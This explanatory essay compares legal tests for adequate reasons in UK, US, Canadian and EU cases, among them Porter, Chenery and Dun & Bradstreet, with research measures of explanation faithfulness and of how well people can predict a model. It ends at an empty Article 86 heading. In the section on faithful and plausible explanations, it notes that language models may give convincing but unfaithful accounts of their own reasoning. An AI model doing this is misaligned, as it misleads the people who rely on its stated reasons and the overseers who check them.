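# Legal Standards for Adequate Explanations and Experimental Tests of Whether People Can Predict AI Behavior

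## What explanations of decisions are for, and two ways to judge them

When a lender refuses someone a loan, the explanation can be judged by whether the applicant understands the refusal well enough to challenge it. It can also be judged by whether someone who has read it can predict what the lender's model would do with a slightly different application. Courts and regulators mostly use the first test, while researchers in machine learning, who build and study systems that learn their rules from data, often use the second. Some explanations would pass both tests, but the tests call for different information.

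*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a description of how a decision-maker took particular inputs and reached a particular conclusion, in terms a human can follow. A lender that tells an applicant "Your time at your address earned too few points" has explained its refusal, whereas a brochure about its commitment to responsible lending would not explain it. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, here the loan applicant. An overseer is a person responsible for approving, correcting or stopping an AI system, such as a credit manager who can override the lender's model.

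Doshi-Velez and Kortz's group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists also proposed that an explanation should let an observer work out how far a given input determined or influenced the result. In practice, it should answer at least one of three questions. What were the main factors? Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? Why did two similar-looking cases come out differently?

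### Ana's application

A hypothetical lender scores each application on income, payment history and time at current address. It adds up the points and accepts anyone who reaches 60. Ana gets 22 for income, 26 for payment history and 4 for time at address. Her total is 52, so the lender refuses her.

This is about as simple as decision models get, and anyone can check the sum by hand, but the sum does not show what "the reason" was. All three factors gave Ana points, and she fell eight short. On the arithmetic alone, the missing eight could have come from any of them.

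To pick out a reason, the lender has to compare the applicant with other people. *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) official commentary on notices of credit refusal, describes one acceptable method, which is to find the factors on which she fell furthest below the average for people at or just above the pass mark. Suppose the averages for applicants who only just pass are 20, 25 and 15 on the three factors.

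| Factor | Ana | Applicants who just pass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 22 | 20 | +2 |
| Payment history | 26 | 25 | +1 |
| Time at address | 4 | 15 | −11 |
| Total | 52 | 60 | −8 |

By this comparison, time at address is the reason for the refusal, and the other two factors counted slightly in Ana's favor. The commentary also permits a comparison with the average for all applicants, and a different set of averages could rank the factors differently. If the factors were measured from zero, payment history would be the largest influence on Ana's score, but that would not be a useful reason for refusing her.

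### Forms an explanation can take

The right-hand column of that table is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each input feature's contribution to the output. For a model that only adds points, you can calculate these scores by subtraction. In most machine-learning models the features interact, so that the effect of income may depend on age or debt, and researchers have to estimate the scores. Two common methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated one's behavior around the case in question, and SHAP, which estimates what a feature adds across many combinations of the other features. Both work from samples, and Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) caution in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* that the result does not necessarily match the model it describes.

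A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the standard example, in which a lender refused you because your income was £30,000 and would have offered you the loan at £45,000. For Ana, 12 points for time at address instead of 4 would have changed the decision if everything else had stayed the same, and so would 30 points for income. Wachter and her co-authors preferred small changes, but thought that several different counterfactuals would often help more than the closest one, because people can change some facts about themselves more easily than others. Changing one fact can also change another. If Ana moves house for a better-paid job, her income score rises, but her time at address starts again from zero.

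A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an answer. If the lender replaced its scorecard with a language model that read Ana's file, the output might be "refuse, because the applicant moved recently". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two heart patients whose records differ only in age. The model gives opposite answers for the two, so age made the difference and the explanation should mention it. A language model has no column of points, like the one on Ana's scorecard, to check the stated reason against.

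All of these examples explain one decision, which researchers call a local explanation. A global explanation covers a whole model. Ana's three scores and the 60-point line explain her refusal locally. A global explanation of the same lender's model would be the complete points table, which lists the points for each income band, each year at an address and each kind of payment history. Ana could use the table to work out her own result and anybody else's, but from her own scores alone she could not tell how many points another year at her address would add. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that local explanations suit people who need a justification for a specific decision, and global ones suit scientific work and the search for bias. Large models have no points table that a person could read, so a global explanation of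 one is usually an approximation, such as a small decision tree that researchers fit to the large model's outputs.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Some writers, Fresz and colleagues among them, call it correctness.

 

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the lender writes to Ana that she has not been in her job long enough. She would probably find this plausible, since lenders do care about such things, but it is unfaithful because the scorecard has no points for employment. If the lender instead cites her short time at her address, the explanation is faithful, but Ana may wonder what that has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB commentary requires lenders to give the actual reason even where its link to creditworthiness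 may be unclear, and gives "age of automobile" as an example.

A letter that gave Ana's income as the reason for her denial would be harder to classify. A higher income would have got her the loan, so a counterfactual explanation that names income is true. But her income score was above the average for people who just passed, so a letter that presented income as the main reason would mislead her.

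Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. Readers cannot tell that an explanation is unfaithful just by reading it, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. This is a serious concern for self-explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training pushes language models toward plausible explanations at the expense of faithful ones.

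An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly separates utility, meaning whether an explanation helps its user achieve a goal, from both faithfulness and plausibility.

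### What people want explanations for

Explanations take time, so people don't demand one for every decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of medicine, where newly qualified doctors explain their decisions to senior colleagues but experienced doctors don't have to, because explaining would take time away from patients. People tend to demand an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, when knowing about an error would be useful, and when they have some reason to suspect one. Ana's refusal clearly meets the first two conditions, but she may need the explanation to find out whether it meets the third.

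Ana might use the explanation to challenge the refusal. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call a decision contestable when its subject has enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke it. The information she needs depends on what went wrong. Grant and Wischik (2020), in *Show Us the Data*, distinguish technical mistakes such as bad data entry, decisions on invidious grounds such as sex or race, and models that are legitimate but inaccurate, such as a mortgage model that ignores the size of the mortgage. If the lender has recorded the wrong date for Ana's move, she needs to know that time at address affected the decision and what her file contains. If she suspects discrimination, she will learn little from her own scores and will need data about other applicants.

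The usual technical explanations are less useful for contesting a decision than their reputation suggests. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) consider an applicant who learns from LIME that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chance of approval. That seems backwards, and she may rightly conclude that the model makes errors somewhere among cases like hers, but this doesn't show that the model made an error about her. The authors think she would be better served by evidence that her file contains wrong information, that neglected facts would overturn the decision, or that equally well-supported models disagree about her case.

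Ana might instead accept the refusal and ask what to change before she applies again. Researchers call this recourse. Unlike a challenge to the refusal, recourse concerns the next decision, and it requires surprisingly little information about how the model works. Grant and Wischik imagine a woman who is refused a license for a fish and chip shop by an algorithm, for convoluted reasons outside her control. If she learns that the decision is effectively random, with a 25% chance of approval, she may sensibly reapply with the same form. If the chance is 0.001%, she may as well give up. Either number helps her decide whether to reapply without giving her an obvious ground for complaint.

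Explanations can also expose error and bias across a whole system. Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for explanations to incompleteness, because a designer cannot list every way a complex system might fail or write down everything that fairness requires. An explanation can reveal some of these gaps. Ana's lender may never have considered that awarding points for time at address disadvantages people who move often. A credit analyst could notice this from the points table, but would need figures on who actually loses points and who later repays to show whether the rule is unfair or inaccurate.

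A court reviewing a decision needs reasons for much the same purpose as an appeal court reading a trial judge's ruling, a comparison Grant and Wischik draw. Reasons let the losing party argue that the decision-maker misapplied a sound rule, or that the rule itself is bad. They also help assure the public that the outcome was not arbitrary, and help people outside the dispute decide how to arrange their own affairs.

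An overseer has a different problem, which is deciding whether to rely on an output, often before anyone has acted on it. Good reliance is calibrated, which means that trust matches how reliable the system is in that situation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that the overseer must therefore leave correct outputs alone as well as catch errors. A credit manager who overrides every refusal would correct a mistaken one if the lender had Ana's address wrong, but would also lend to many people who will not repay. The manager needs to know where the scorecard tends to fail, so an explanation of Ana's case helps only as far as it applies to other cases.

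### The two standards

The legal adequacy standard is the test a court or regulator applies to decide whether the reasons given for a decision are legally sufficient. Broadly, the reasons must let the affected person understand and challenge the decision, though the exact wording of the test varies between courts and statutes.

The prediction standard is how well someone with the explanation can predict the model's outputs, which researchers call simulatability. A prediction test measures this by having a person or another model guess the outputs, usually both with and without the explanation. A guess is correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong.

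Ana's letter shows how the two standards differ. Under the CFPB commentary, the lender may give the reason as "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. A second applicant earns a little less than Ana, has nearly as good a payment history and has lived at the same address for years. He scores 18, 25 and 16, a total of 59, and the lender refuses him too, but a predictor given Ana's letter and file would naturally guess that he is accepted. Ana doesn't need to predict his result to use the letter, because she can still ask what date the lender has on file for her move and dispute the refusal if the date is wrong.

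## What courts require of reasons given by public bodies

Much of the English law on whether reasons are good enough comes from disputes about planning permission. An owner who wants to build on land, or to keep a building already there, usually needs permission from the local council. If the council refuses, the owner can appeal to the minister responsible for planning, and an inspector often decides the appeal on the minister's behalf. After a public inquiry, the inspector must give written reasons. The losing side can then go to court, where the judge decides only whether the inspector acted lawfully, not whether the building should stand. Inadequate reasons can be enough to overturn the decision.

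English courts still apply the summary of this law that the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, gave in *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004).

### Mrs Porter's mobile home

Mrs Porter, a 62-year-old Romany Gypsy, bought a plot in Buckinghamshire in 1985 and lived there with her husband in a mobile home without planning permission. The plot was in the Green Belt, protected land where national policy allowed "inappropriate development" only in "very special circumstances" that clearly outweighed the harm. She lost most of an appeal in 1994 and all of another in 1998, but in 2002 a different inspector let her stay.

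His reasons were short. She was a Gypsy, she had no other site in the area to go to, and she had chronic ill-health, including severe arthritis, asthma and diabetes. Moving would disrupt her treatment and probably make her health worse. He said he disagreed with the 1998 decision because the council's own Gypsy sites no longer had the little spare room they had then, and her health had declined considerably. The permission was for her alone, and the home had to be removed once she no longer needed it.

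The council challenged the decision and lost before the first judge, but the Court of Appeal sided with it. The court thought a list of hardships was not enough to override Green Belt policy without "a much fuller analysis", and feared that a mere "catalogue of hardship" would devalue the idea of very special circumstances. It objected that the inspector had not discussed how long Mrs Porter had lived there unlawfully. The judges themselves raised the point that the reasons were inadequate, which the council had not argued in its appeal.

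The Lords disagreed and restored the permission. Lord Brown, who gave the only full opinion, found the inspector's reasoning "clear and ample". The law was not in dispute and, by the end, neither were the facts. The inspector had to make a value judgment about whether the hardship justified the harm. Others might have judged differently, but "there is no mystery as to what moved the inspector". The applicant's years of unlawful occupation mattered little, because her case rested on her illness and the lack of another site. The inspector had also recorded this history and plainly knew about it.

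The two courts disagreed about how far the inspector had to explain a value judgment. The Court of Appeal wanted to know why these hardships outweighed the protection of the Green Belt, but the Lords were satisfied with knowing which hardships he had relied on and that he had found them weighty enough.

### The elements of the test

Lord Brown's summary begins with the requirement that reasons be intelligible and adequate. In *Save Britain's Heritage v Number 1 Poultry Ltd* (1991), an earlier House of Lords case about demolishing a protected building, Lord Bridge treated unintelligible reasons as equivalent to no reasons. Intelligibility rarely causes trouble, though, and most of the argument is about adequacy.

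Adequate reasons must let the reader understand why the matter was decided as it was, what the decision-maker concluded on the "principal important controversial issues", and how any issue of law or fact was resolved. They can be brief and need not mention every relevant consideration. How much detail they need depends on the issues in the case, not on the importance of the decision. Lord Bridge emphatically rejected a higher standard of reasoning for more important decisions, and Lord Brown suspected that the Court of Appeal had applied one out of concern for the Green Belt.

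Decision letters go to people who took part in the dispute and already know the case, so the inspector need not repeat every argument. Lord Brown quotes a judge who said that the inspector "is not writing an examination paper". In an earlier planning case, reported in Estates Gazette's *Stephenson v Secretary of State for the Environment and another*, the judge had asked for reasons that "an informed and intelligent reader" could understand. A letter would not be inadequate just because a neighbor who missed the inquiry might find it baffling.

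Reasons are also defective if they leave a substantial doubt about whether the decision-maker made a legal error, such as misreading a policy. Judges do not readily infer such an error from a gap in the reasons. Lord Brown adopted another judge's distinction between "genuine" doubt, which arises from a straightforward reading of the decision letter, and "forensic" doubt, which a lawyer can create by picking at its wording.

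Finally, the challenger has to show that the inadequate reasons caused them substantial prejudice, meaning real harm to their interests. This requirement makes adequacy depend on what the challenger needed the reasons for, which is why prediction is legally relevant.

### What a loser should be able to predict

Lord Bridge expected substantial prejudice to arise in one of three ways, which Lord Brown quotes at paragraph 30 of *Porter*. The reasons may be so obscure that the losing party cannot tell whether the decision was within the law. A developer who was refused permission may be unable "reasonably to assess the prospects of succeeding" with a different scheme. An opponent of development, such as a council or a conservation group, may be unable to tell how the decision will affect future applications.

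The developer and the opponent want to predict future decisions, whereas doubt about legality concerns a decision already made. Their needs are close to what researchers test. A developer who reads a refusal may ask whether a building two floors lower would pass. Researchers would call this counterfactual simulation, which means predicting the output for a changed input after seeing the output and explanation for the original. An opponent who asks how the inspector's approach would apply to someone else's application is doing something closer to forward simulation, which means predicting an output from the input and an explanation.

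Mrs Porter's letter can serve as a rough test of the comparison. The first two rows below are real, and the others are hypothetical variations on her case.

| Case | Other site available? | Health | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 appeal | Some, limited | Poor, but better than in 2002 | Refused |
| 2002 appeal | None | Serious chronic illness | Allowed |
| A place comes free on a council site | Yes | Serious chronic illness | Unclear |
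| She recovers | None | Good | Unclear |
| Same facts, but she is not a Gypsy | None | Serious chronic illness | Unclear |

An informed reader could explain the difference between the first two rows, because the inspector explained it himself. The other rows are harder, because he wrote that Mrs Porter's status, her health and the lack of a site were sufficient in combination, without saying whether any two of them would have been. A reader might guess that she would have lost if a council site had been vacant, but could not confirm this from the letter. The letter would probably do poorly in a test that changed one fact at a time, yet the Lords found it more than adequate. In fairness to the Lords, the council had little need to make predictions from the letter, since the permission covered only Mrs Porter.

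Other cases show how loose the predictive requirement is. In *Linden Developments Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport* (2002), a developer complained that the inspector who refused its large scheme had not said what size would have been acceptable. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector did not have to say, because the developer had insisted that only a large scheme would do and so lost nothing by not hearing about smaller ones. In *Save*, according to Estates Gazette, the minister did not have to define the limits of the policy he was applying and could treat the case as depending on its own special circumstances. Such a decision tells opponents that it may have little bearing on the next one, which satisfies Lord Bridge's requirement that they be able to see "what, if any" impact there would be.

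No court has set a numerical standard for how accurately a developer must be able to assess its prospects. Judges also do not compare what the developer could predict with and without the decision letter, as a researcher would. An experienced developer who knows the local plan may be able to assess its prospects fairly well before reading the letter.

Someone predicting a planning decision also faces a difficulty that does not arise with a fixed AI model, because a different inspector may decide the next application. Under the law, inspectors should take earlier decisions seriously, which reduces this uncertainty. They may disagree with an earlier decision, but they should explain why. In *North Wiltshire DC v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1993), one inspector had found that a site in a walled garden lay outside the limits of a village, and a later inspector allowed a house on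 part of the same land. The council successfully argued that the later inspector had not explained why he differed.

That duty protects people who act on the reasons they were given. In *Dunster Properties Ltd v The First Secretary of State and Another* (2007), a developer produced a new design after a refusal. The council's planning officers supported it, but an inspector refused it too. The Court of Appeal held that an inspector ought to give reasons for departing from a previous inspector's decision.

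This protection has limits, because a developer can make a sensible prediction from adequate reasons, turn out to be wrong, and have no legal complaint. In Estates Gazette's *Standard Securities Estates Ltd v Secretary of State for the Environment*, a developer wanted to build a block of flats in a back garden in Surrey. The first refusal gave no sign that flats were unacceptable in principle, so the developer changed the scheme to meet the objections. A second inspector refused the revised scheme because of its appearance, and the developer's court challenge failed.

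The Court of Appeal restated the predictive element in November 2025, in *Stop Portland Waste Incinerator v Secretary of State for Housing* (2025). It said that reasons should enable unsuccessful opponents to understand how the approach behind a decision may affect future applications. Campaigners had challenged permission for a waste incinerator on the Isle of Portland, in Dorset. The county's waste plan favored treating waste close to where people produce it, and most of Dorset's waste comes from the other side of the county. They said the minister, who had adopted her inspector's reasoning, never properly explained how the site met this "proximity principle".

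Lord Justice Holgate found the reasons ample. The inspector had accepted that another site, at Canford Magna, might fit the plan's geography better, but it was in the Green Belt and too small. Dorset's waste was going to other counties and overseas, so even a distant incinerator within the county would reduce the distance it traveled. The judge called it "untenable" to suggest that opponents did not know why they had lost or what the decision meant for future applications. They knew which considerations had counted. But they would have had trouble predicting the result if someone had proposed a somewhat larger plant at Canford Magna with half the damage to the Green Belt, because the inspector did not indicate how much harm would change the outcome.

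### When reasons fail

The best recent example of a successful challenge is the UK Supreme Court's *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017). A developer wanted to build 521 homes and a retirement village in a protected valley near Dover, along with a hotel and other works on a nearby hilltop. In a report of about 135 pages, the council's planning officers recommended permitting only 365 homes, to spare the most exposed part of the valley. The council's economic advisers thought the smaller scheme would still be viable, but the developer's consultants disagreed. The planning committee voted to permit all 521 homes.

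Environmental regulations required the council to publish its main reasons, but it never did. It pointed instead to the minutes, in which three councilors had said that fewer homes "could jeopardise the viability of the scheme" and that screening could minimize the harm to the landscape. The Supreme Court found that, even if those three spoke for the majority, nothing explained why they had rejected their own advisers' view on viability, or how screening would work when the officers had said it would be "largely ineffective". The councilors had also dropped a mechanism to ensure the hotel was built, although the hotel was one of the benefits that supposedly justified the damage. These gaps raised a substantial doubt about whether the committee had understood the key issues, and the court quashed the permission.

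*Porter* and *Dover* can be reconciled because the inspector in Mrs Porter's case had not rejected any expert evidence, whereas the Dover committee went against expert advice without making clear why. If the councilors had followed their officers' recommendation, the officers' report could have supplied the reasons, and the councilors might not have needed to give any of their own.

Lord Carnwath, who gave the judgment, also doubted whether Lord Bridge was right to treat inadequacy and prejudice as a single question, since it is hard to say what harm defective reasons have done before deciding what is wrong with them. But like Lord Bridge, he was interested in later cases, and he said that controversial decisions that depart from important policies call for public explanation partly because they have "lasting relevance for the application of policy in future cases".

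The council offered to write its reasons retrospectively. The court refused, and noted that the council had not tried to do so in the more than two years since it granted permission. Lord Carnwath thought this perhaps underlined how hard it was to reconstruct the committee's reasons from the minutes.

### The American rule

American courts have a firmer rule against reasons given after the decision. Under *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), a court must judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency actually relied on. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, had stopped a utility company's managers from benefiting fully from shares they bought while the company was reorganizing. It based its order on principles from earlier court decisions. The Supreme Court held that those decisions did not support the order, and refused to uphold it on other grounds that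 the Commission could have given but had not. The Commission then reached the same result for new reasons based on its own experience of reorganizations, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947.

Although the managers lost either way, the rule made the agency, rather than its lawyers or a judge, take responsibility for the reasoning. The law had not always required this. Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, describes a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a regulation because the agency's lawyer could suggest a plausible justification that the agency might have had.

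A more recent tax case illustrates the *Chenery* approach. The US tax agency, the IRS, had refused to reward a whistleblower for certain years because, it said, her application was "tainted" and so could not have helped its investigation. In the ruling published on FindLaw, the appeal judges found that the record did not support this reason and sent the matter back.

*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) requires an agency to examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation, including a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". As Pierce quotes the opinion, a rule will normally be unlawful if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem, offered an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion so implausible that neither a difference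 of view nor agency expertise could explain it.

The case concerned a rule that new cars must have airbags or automatic seatbelts. Under a new administration, the road safety agency rescinded the rule, largely because manufacturers planned to fit belts that drivers could detach and leave detached. That was arguably a reason to reject detachable belts, but the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone, and the Supreme Court held the rescission arbitrary.

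In England, a public body's reasons must allow developers to assess their prospects. *State Farm* sets no similar requirement for the people an agency regulates. The closest American rule requires an agency that changes its policy to acknowledge and explain the change. Even so, judges sometimes ask what an agency would have done on different facts.

*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) concerned the US environmental regulator's plan for cutting air pollution across 23 states. Courts put the plan on hold in several of those states, and critics asked whether the same limits would still make sense for the rest. The Supreme Court blocked enforcement of the plan while litigation continued because it thought the agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer. The critics' question was a counterfactual one about the agency's own method, and the agency's explanation did not let readers answer it. Wildermuth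 (2026) counts the decision among several that show the Court's skepticism of federal agencies.

*FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) had the opposite outcome. The Food and Drug Administration had rejected applications to sell flavored e-cigarettes, and the applicants said its earlier guidance had led them to expect that less evidence would be enough. In effect, they complained that they had relied on the agency's explanation and predicted wrongly. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. As LexPlug's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* summarizes the rule, an agency acts lawfully if the standards it applies are a natural outgrowth of its guidance and it has not changed position without explanation. The court did not need to find out how most applicants had understood the guidance. Carlton Fields' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* notes that the FDA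 had issued boilerplate denials for millions of products, and describes the ruling as a reminder of how much deference agencies still receive.

In the same case, the FDA had not read the applicants' marketing plans, although it had earlier called such plans important. Under *Chenery*, a court normally sends a flawed decision back to the agency to reconsider, but it need not do so when the error had no bearing on the result. If failing to read the plans was a mistake, a judge would therefore have to predict what the FDA would have decided had it read them.

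*State Farm* may not remain so demanding. Bolinder (2026) argues that judges reviewing agencies for arbitrariness must be highly deferential. Pierce favors a strong duty to give reasons but concedes that the statute behind it, the Administrative Procedure Act, requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. He thinks the current Supreme Court could use that text to make a good case for overruling *State Farm*. The Court had not done so by the summer of 2026, when *Summer 2026 Update*, a supplement to Hickman, Pierce and Walker's administrative law casebook (2026), listed *Ohio* and *Wages* as the recent cases to teach on the subject. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Emphasizes That Threshold Questions Can Reshape Regulatory Litigation* (2026) points out that recent rulings were decided on preliminary questions, such as whether a court can review the action at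 all, so many disputes may never reach the question of whether an agency's reasons were adequate.

### Canada's standard

Canadian courts look for justification, transparency and intelligibility, which the Supreme Court of Canada made central to its 2019 decision in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov*. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false names. People born in Canada are normally citizens, with an exception for children of diplomats and of certain other representatives or employees of foreign governments. The official in charge of citizenship records decided that the exception covered children of spies and canceled Vavilov's citizenship certificate.

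The court found the decision unreasonable because the official had not dealt with other parts of the law, which suggested that the exception applied only to people with diplomatic privileges. Vavilov's parents did not have these privileges. A decision must rest on coherent reasoning and be justifiable on the facts and the law. As in England, judges read the reasons in context and do not demand perfection, but as under *Chenery*, they may not fill a fundamental gap with reasons of their own.

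In Canada, *Vavilov* requires reasons to reflect the stakes when a decision has severe consequences for someone, whereas Lord Bridge in *Save* wanted one standard for every planning decision, large or small. The Canadian court applied its approach again in *Pepa v. Canada* (2025). A woman's visa had expired, so an immigration tribunal refused to hear her appeal against removal from the country, and the court set aside that refusal.

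*Vavilov* also comes closest to a standard based on actual readers. The court said that public power must be justified, intelligible and transparent "to the individuals subject to it", not merely in the abstract. But a judge still decides whether the reasons meet that standard.

### The judge as reader

Judges in all three countries assess reasons by reading them, usually alongside the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker had. Even skilled readers like these can disagree about whether the same reasons explain enough. Before *Porter*, the House of Lords had heard three appeals about the adequacy of reasons in planning cases. In each one, the first judge rejected the challenge, the Court of Appeal accepted it and the Lords rejected it again. *Porter* followed the same pattern. The judges disagreed partly about how much the law demands, so the pattern does not show that the documents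 confused anyone.

In practice, English judges infer from the documents whether a lack of adequate reasons prejudiced the challenger. Evidence about actual readers might also seem relevant, because Lord Brown said that the challenger must "genuinely" have suffered from the lack. The Portland campaign group had about 650 supporters, and its coordinator gave written evidence to the court. Lord Justice Holgate concluded that the opponents knew why they had lost and what the decision meant for later applications, but his judgment mentions no attempt to ask the supporters to explain the decision or predict the next one.

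## What the law requires when a machine makes the decision

Unlike a planning inspector, who explains a refusal by describing his own reasoning, a company that explains an automated refusal is describing software, which another company may have built. Private companies have no general duty to give reasons, so the people they turn down depend on particular statutes. In Europe the most important is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In the United States, lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, when an automated system usually meant a scorecard like Ana's.

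The GDPR restricts decisions that an organization makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows them in some circumstances, such as when they are necessary for a contract, but the person affected can then ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. She can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in its preamble, and scholars argued intensely about whether anyone had one, as State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues recount in *The explanation dialogues* (2025). In February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, recognized "a genuine right to an explanation" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

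### The ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court called CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her insufficiently creditworthy. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court had held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies on it heavily. Dun & Bradstreet can therefore owe CK the explanation, even though the phone operator refused the contract.

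Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". She could not tell from this how many points her age or address had earned, or how many she needed.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to tell CK more. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that its trade secrets exempted it. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the GDPR, because CK still could not understand how it had arrived at her score. That ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused to act because it thought the company had already told her enough. The company had told her nothing new since losing the case. CK challenged the city's refusal in the Vienna Administrative Court, which then had to work out exactly what the company must hand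 over. It asked the Court of Justice what EU law required, and the Court of Justice answered more than five years after the 2019 ruling.

The dispute was only about information, and winning it would not get CK the phone contract. In English planning law, by contrast, a court can overturn a decision because the reasons given for it were inadequate.

### What counts as an explanation

The court began with the word "meaningful", whose equivalents differ across the GDPR's language versions. The Dutch word means "useful" and the Romanian word means "relevant", while the English and German words can suggest both that the information is understandable and that it has some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be both relevant and intelligible.

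The court held at paragraph 58 that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data to produce the result. The explanation must also be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. The court derived the right to an explanation from the right to contest a decision, which would not fully protect people who could not understand why the decision was made.

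Under paragraph 59, a company cannot comply by simply sending a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step of the process in detail. The judges thought neither would be concise and intelligible enough, even if it were completely accurate. Under paragraph 61, the company also cannot use its system's complexity as a reason to refuse an explanation.

Researchers who test only whether people can predict a system's output would probably rate the formula much higher, because someone with Dun & Bradstreet's full formula, the relevant data and a computer could predict every score it produces. The formula fails in law because the explanation is for CK, who may have neither the skill nor the patience to use it. But the court objected only to the "mere communication" of a complex formula. A company could presumably send the formula with a plain explanation, and Ana's points table might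 be acceptable by itself, since she only has to add up three numbers.

The court was more tentative about what would be enough, saying at paragraph 62 that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and the closest the judgment comes to the researchers' standard.

It is unclear how many such changes a company has to describe. Suppose Ana's lender tells her that six years at her address would have been enough. She now knows the result for one altered version of her application, but she still cannot work out whether three years and a small pay rise would have been enough. A researcher running a prediction test would want to ask about that sort of case, because the explanation did not already include the answer.

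It is similarly unclear how much CK needs to understand. In the English text of the judgment, the explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the company used. The court's press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how the company used them. The press release is not binding, but its version fits better with the duty to explain the procedure actually applied, because CK would learn little about the procedure from a bare list of data.

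### Checking the explanation

CK had a particular reason to distrust what Dun & Bradstreet told her. According to the Vienna court, the information it gave her, including her score, indicated very good credit standing. But the phone company had received an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet had apparently explained a different result from the one that led the phone company to refuse her a contract.

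The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said the company should disclose at least the personal data that went into each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. An age factor, for example, might give everyone from 30 to 39 the same value.

With this information, CK could recalculate her own score, but she could not tell whether the company used that formula on anyone or had put it together afterwards to fit her result. The expert therefore also wanted a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and six months after hers.

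The list would help Ana check her lender's explanation. The lender could invent three numbers that add up to 52 and send her those. If the list showed that other people with the same time at address also got 4 points, she would have some evidence that the points table was real. It would also show her other people's data, so the Vienna court suggested that the company could disguise their identities or show the list only to a court or regulator. The court worried that without any such check, companies could give false explanations and the right to information would be worthless.

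The Luxembourg judges did not adopt the expert's list. They answered the question of checking and the general question of what information is "meaningful" together, with a duty to explain the procedure and principles actually applied. They did not say that the recipient must be able to verify an explanation for it to be adequate.

They dealt with three related problems separately. If CK wants to check whether her date of birth is correct, she can use her ordinary right of access to her personal data (paragraph 63). If the company never gave her the profile that it sent to the phone operator, she can use the same right to obtain it (64). If the two results differ, the company has to explain the difference and how it reached the one that counted (65). That should help CK considerably, because it prevents the company from explaining some other score instead.

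If a company thinks the information contains other people's data or trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see (73 to 76). The authority or court must decide case by case, so the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not permit an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

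The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority or court receiving this material should itself check that the company's explanation was accurate. The judgment requires the recipient to decide on access but does not mention a duty to test the explanation. An authority could probably test it anyway, because the GDPR lets it obtain all the information it needs for its tasks. It could, for example, run the scoring system with a changed address and see whether the result changes as the company says.

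The phrase "actually applied" makes what researchers call faithfulness a legal requirement. The court did not say how to measure it, and a customer who receives a plausible, concise and false explanation may never find out that it is false. CK noticed a problem only because the company's account was so hard to reconcile with the refusal.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

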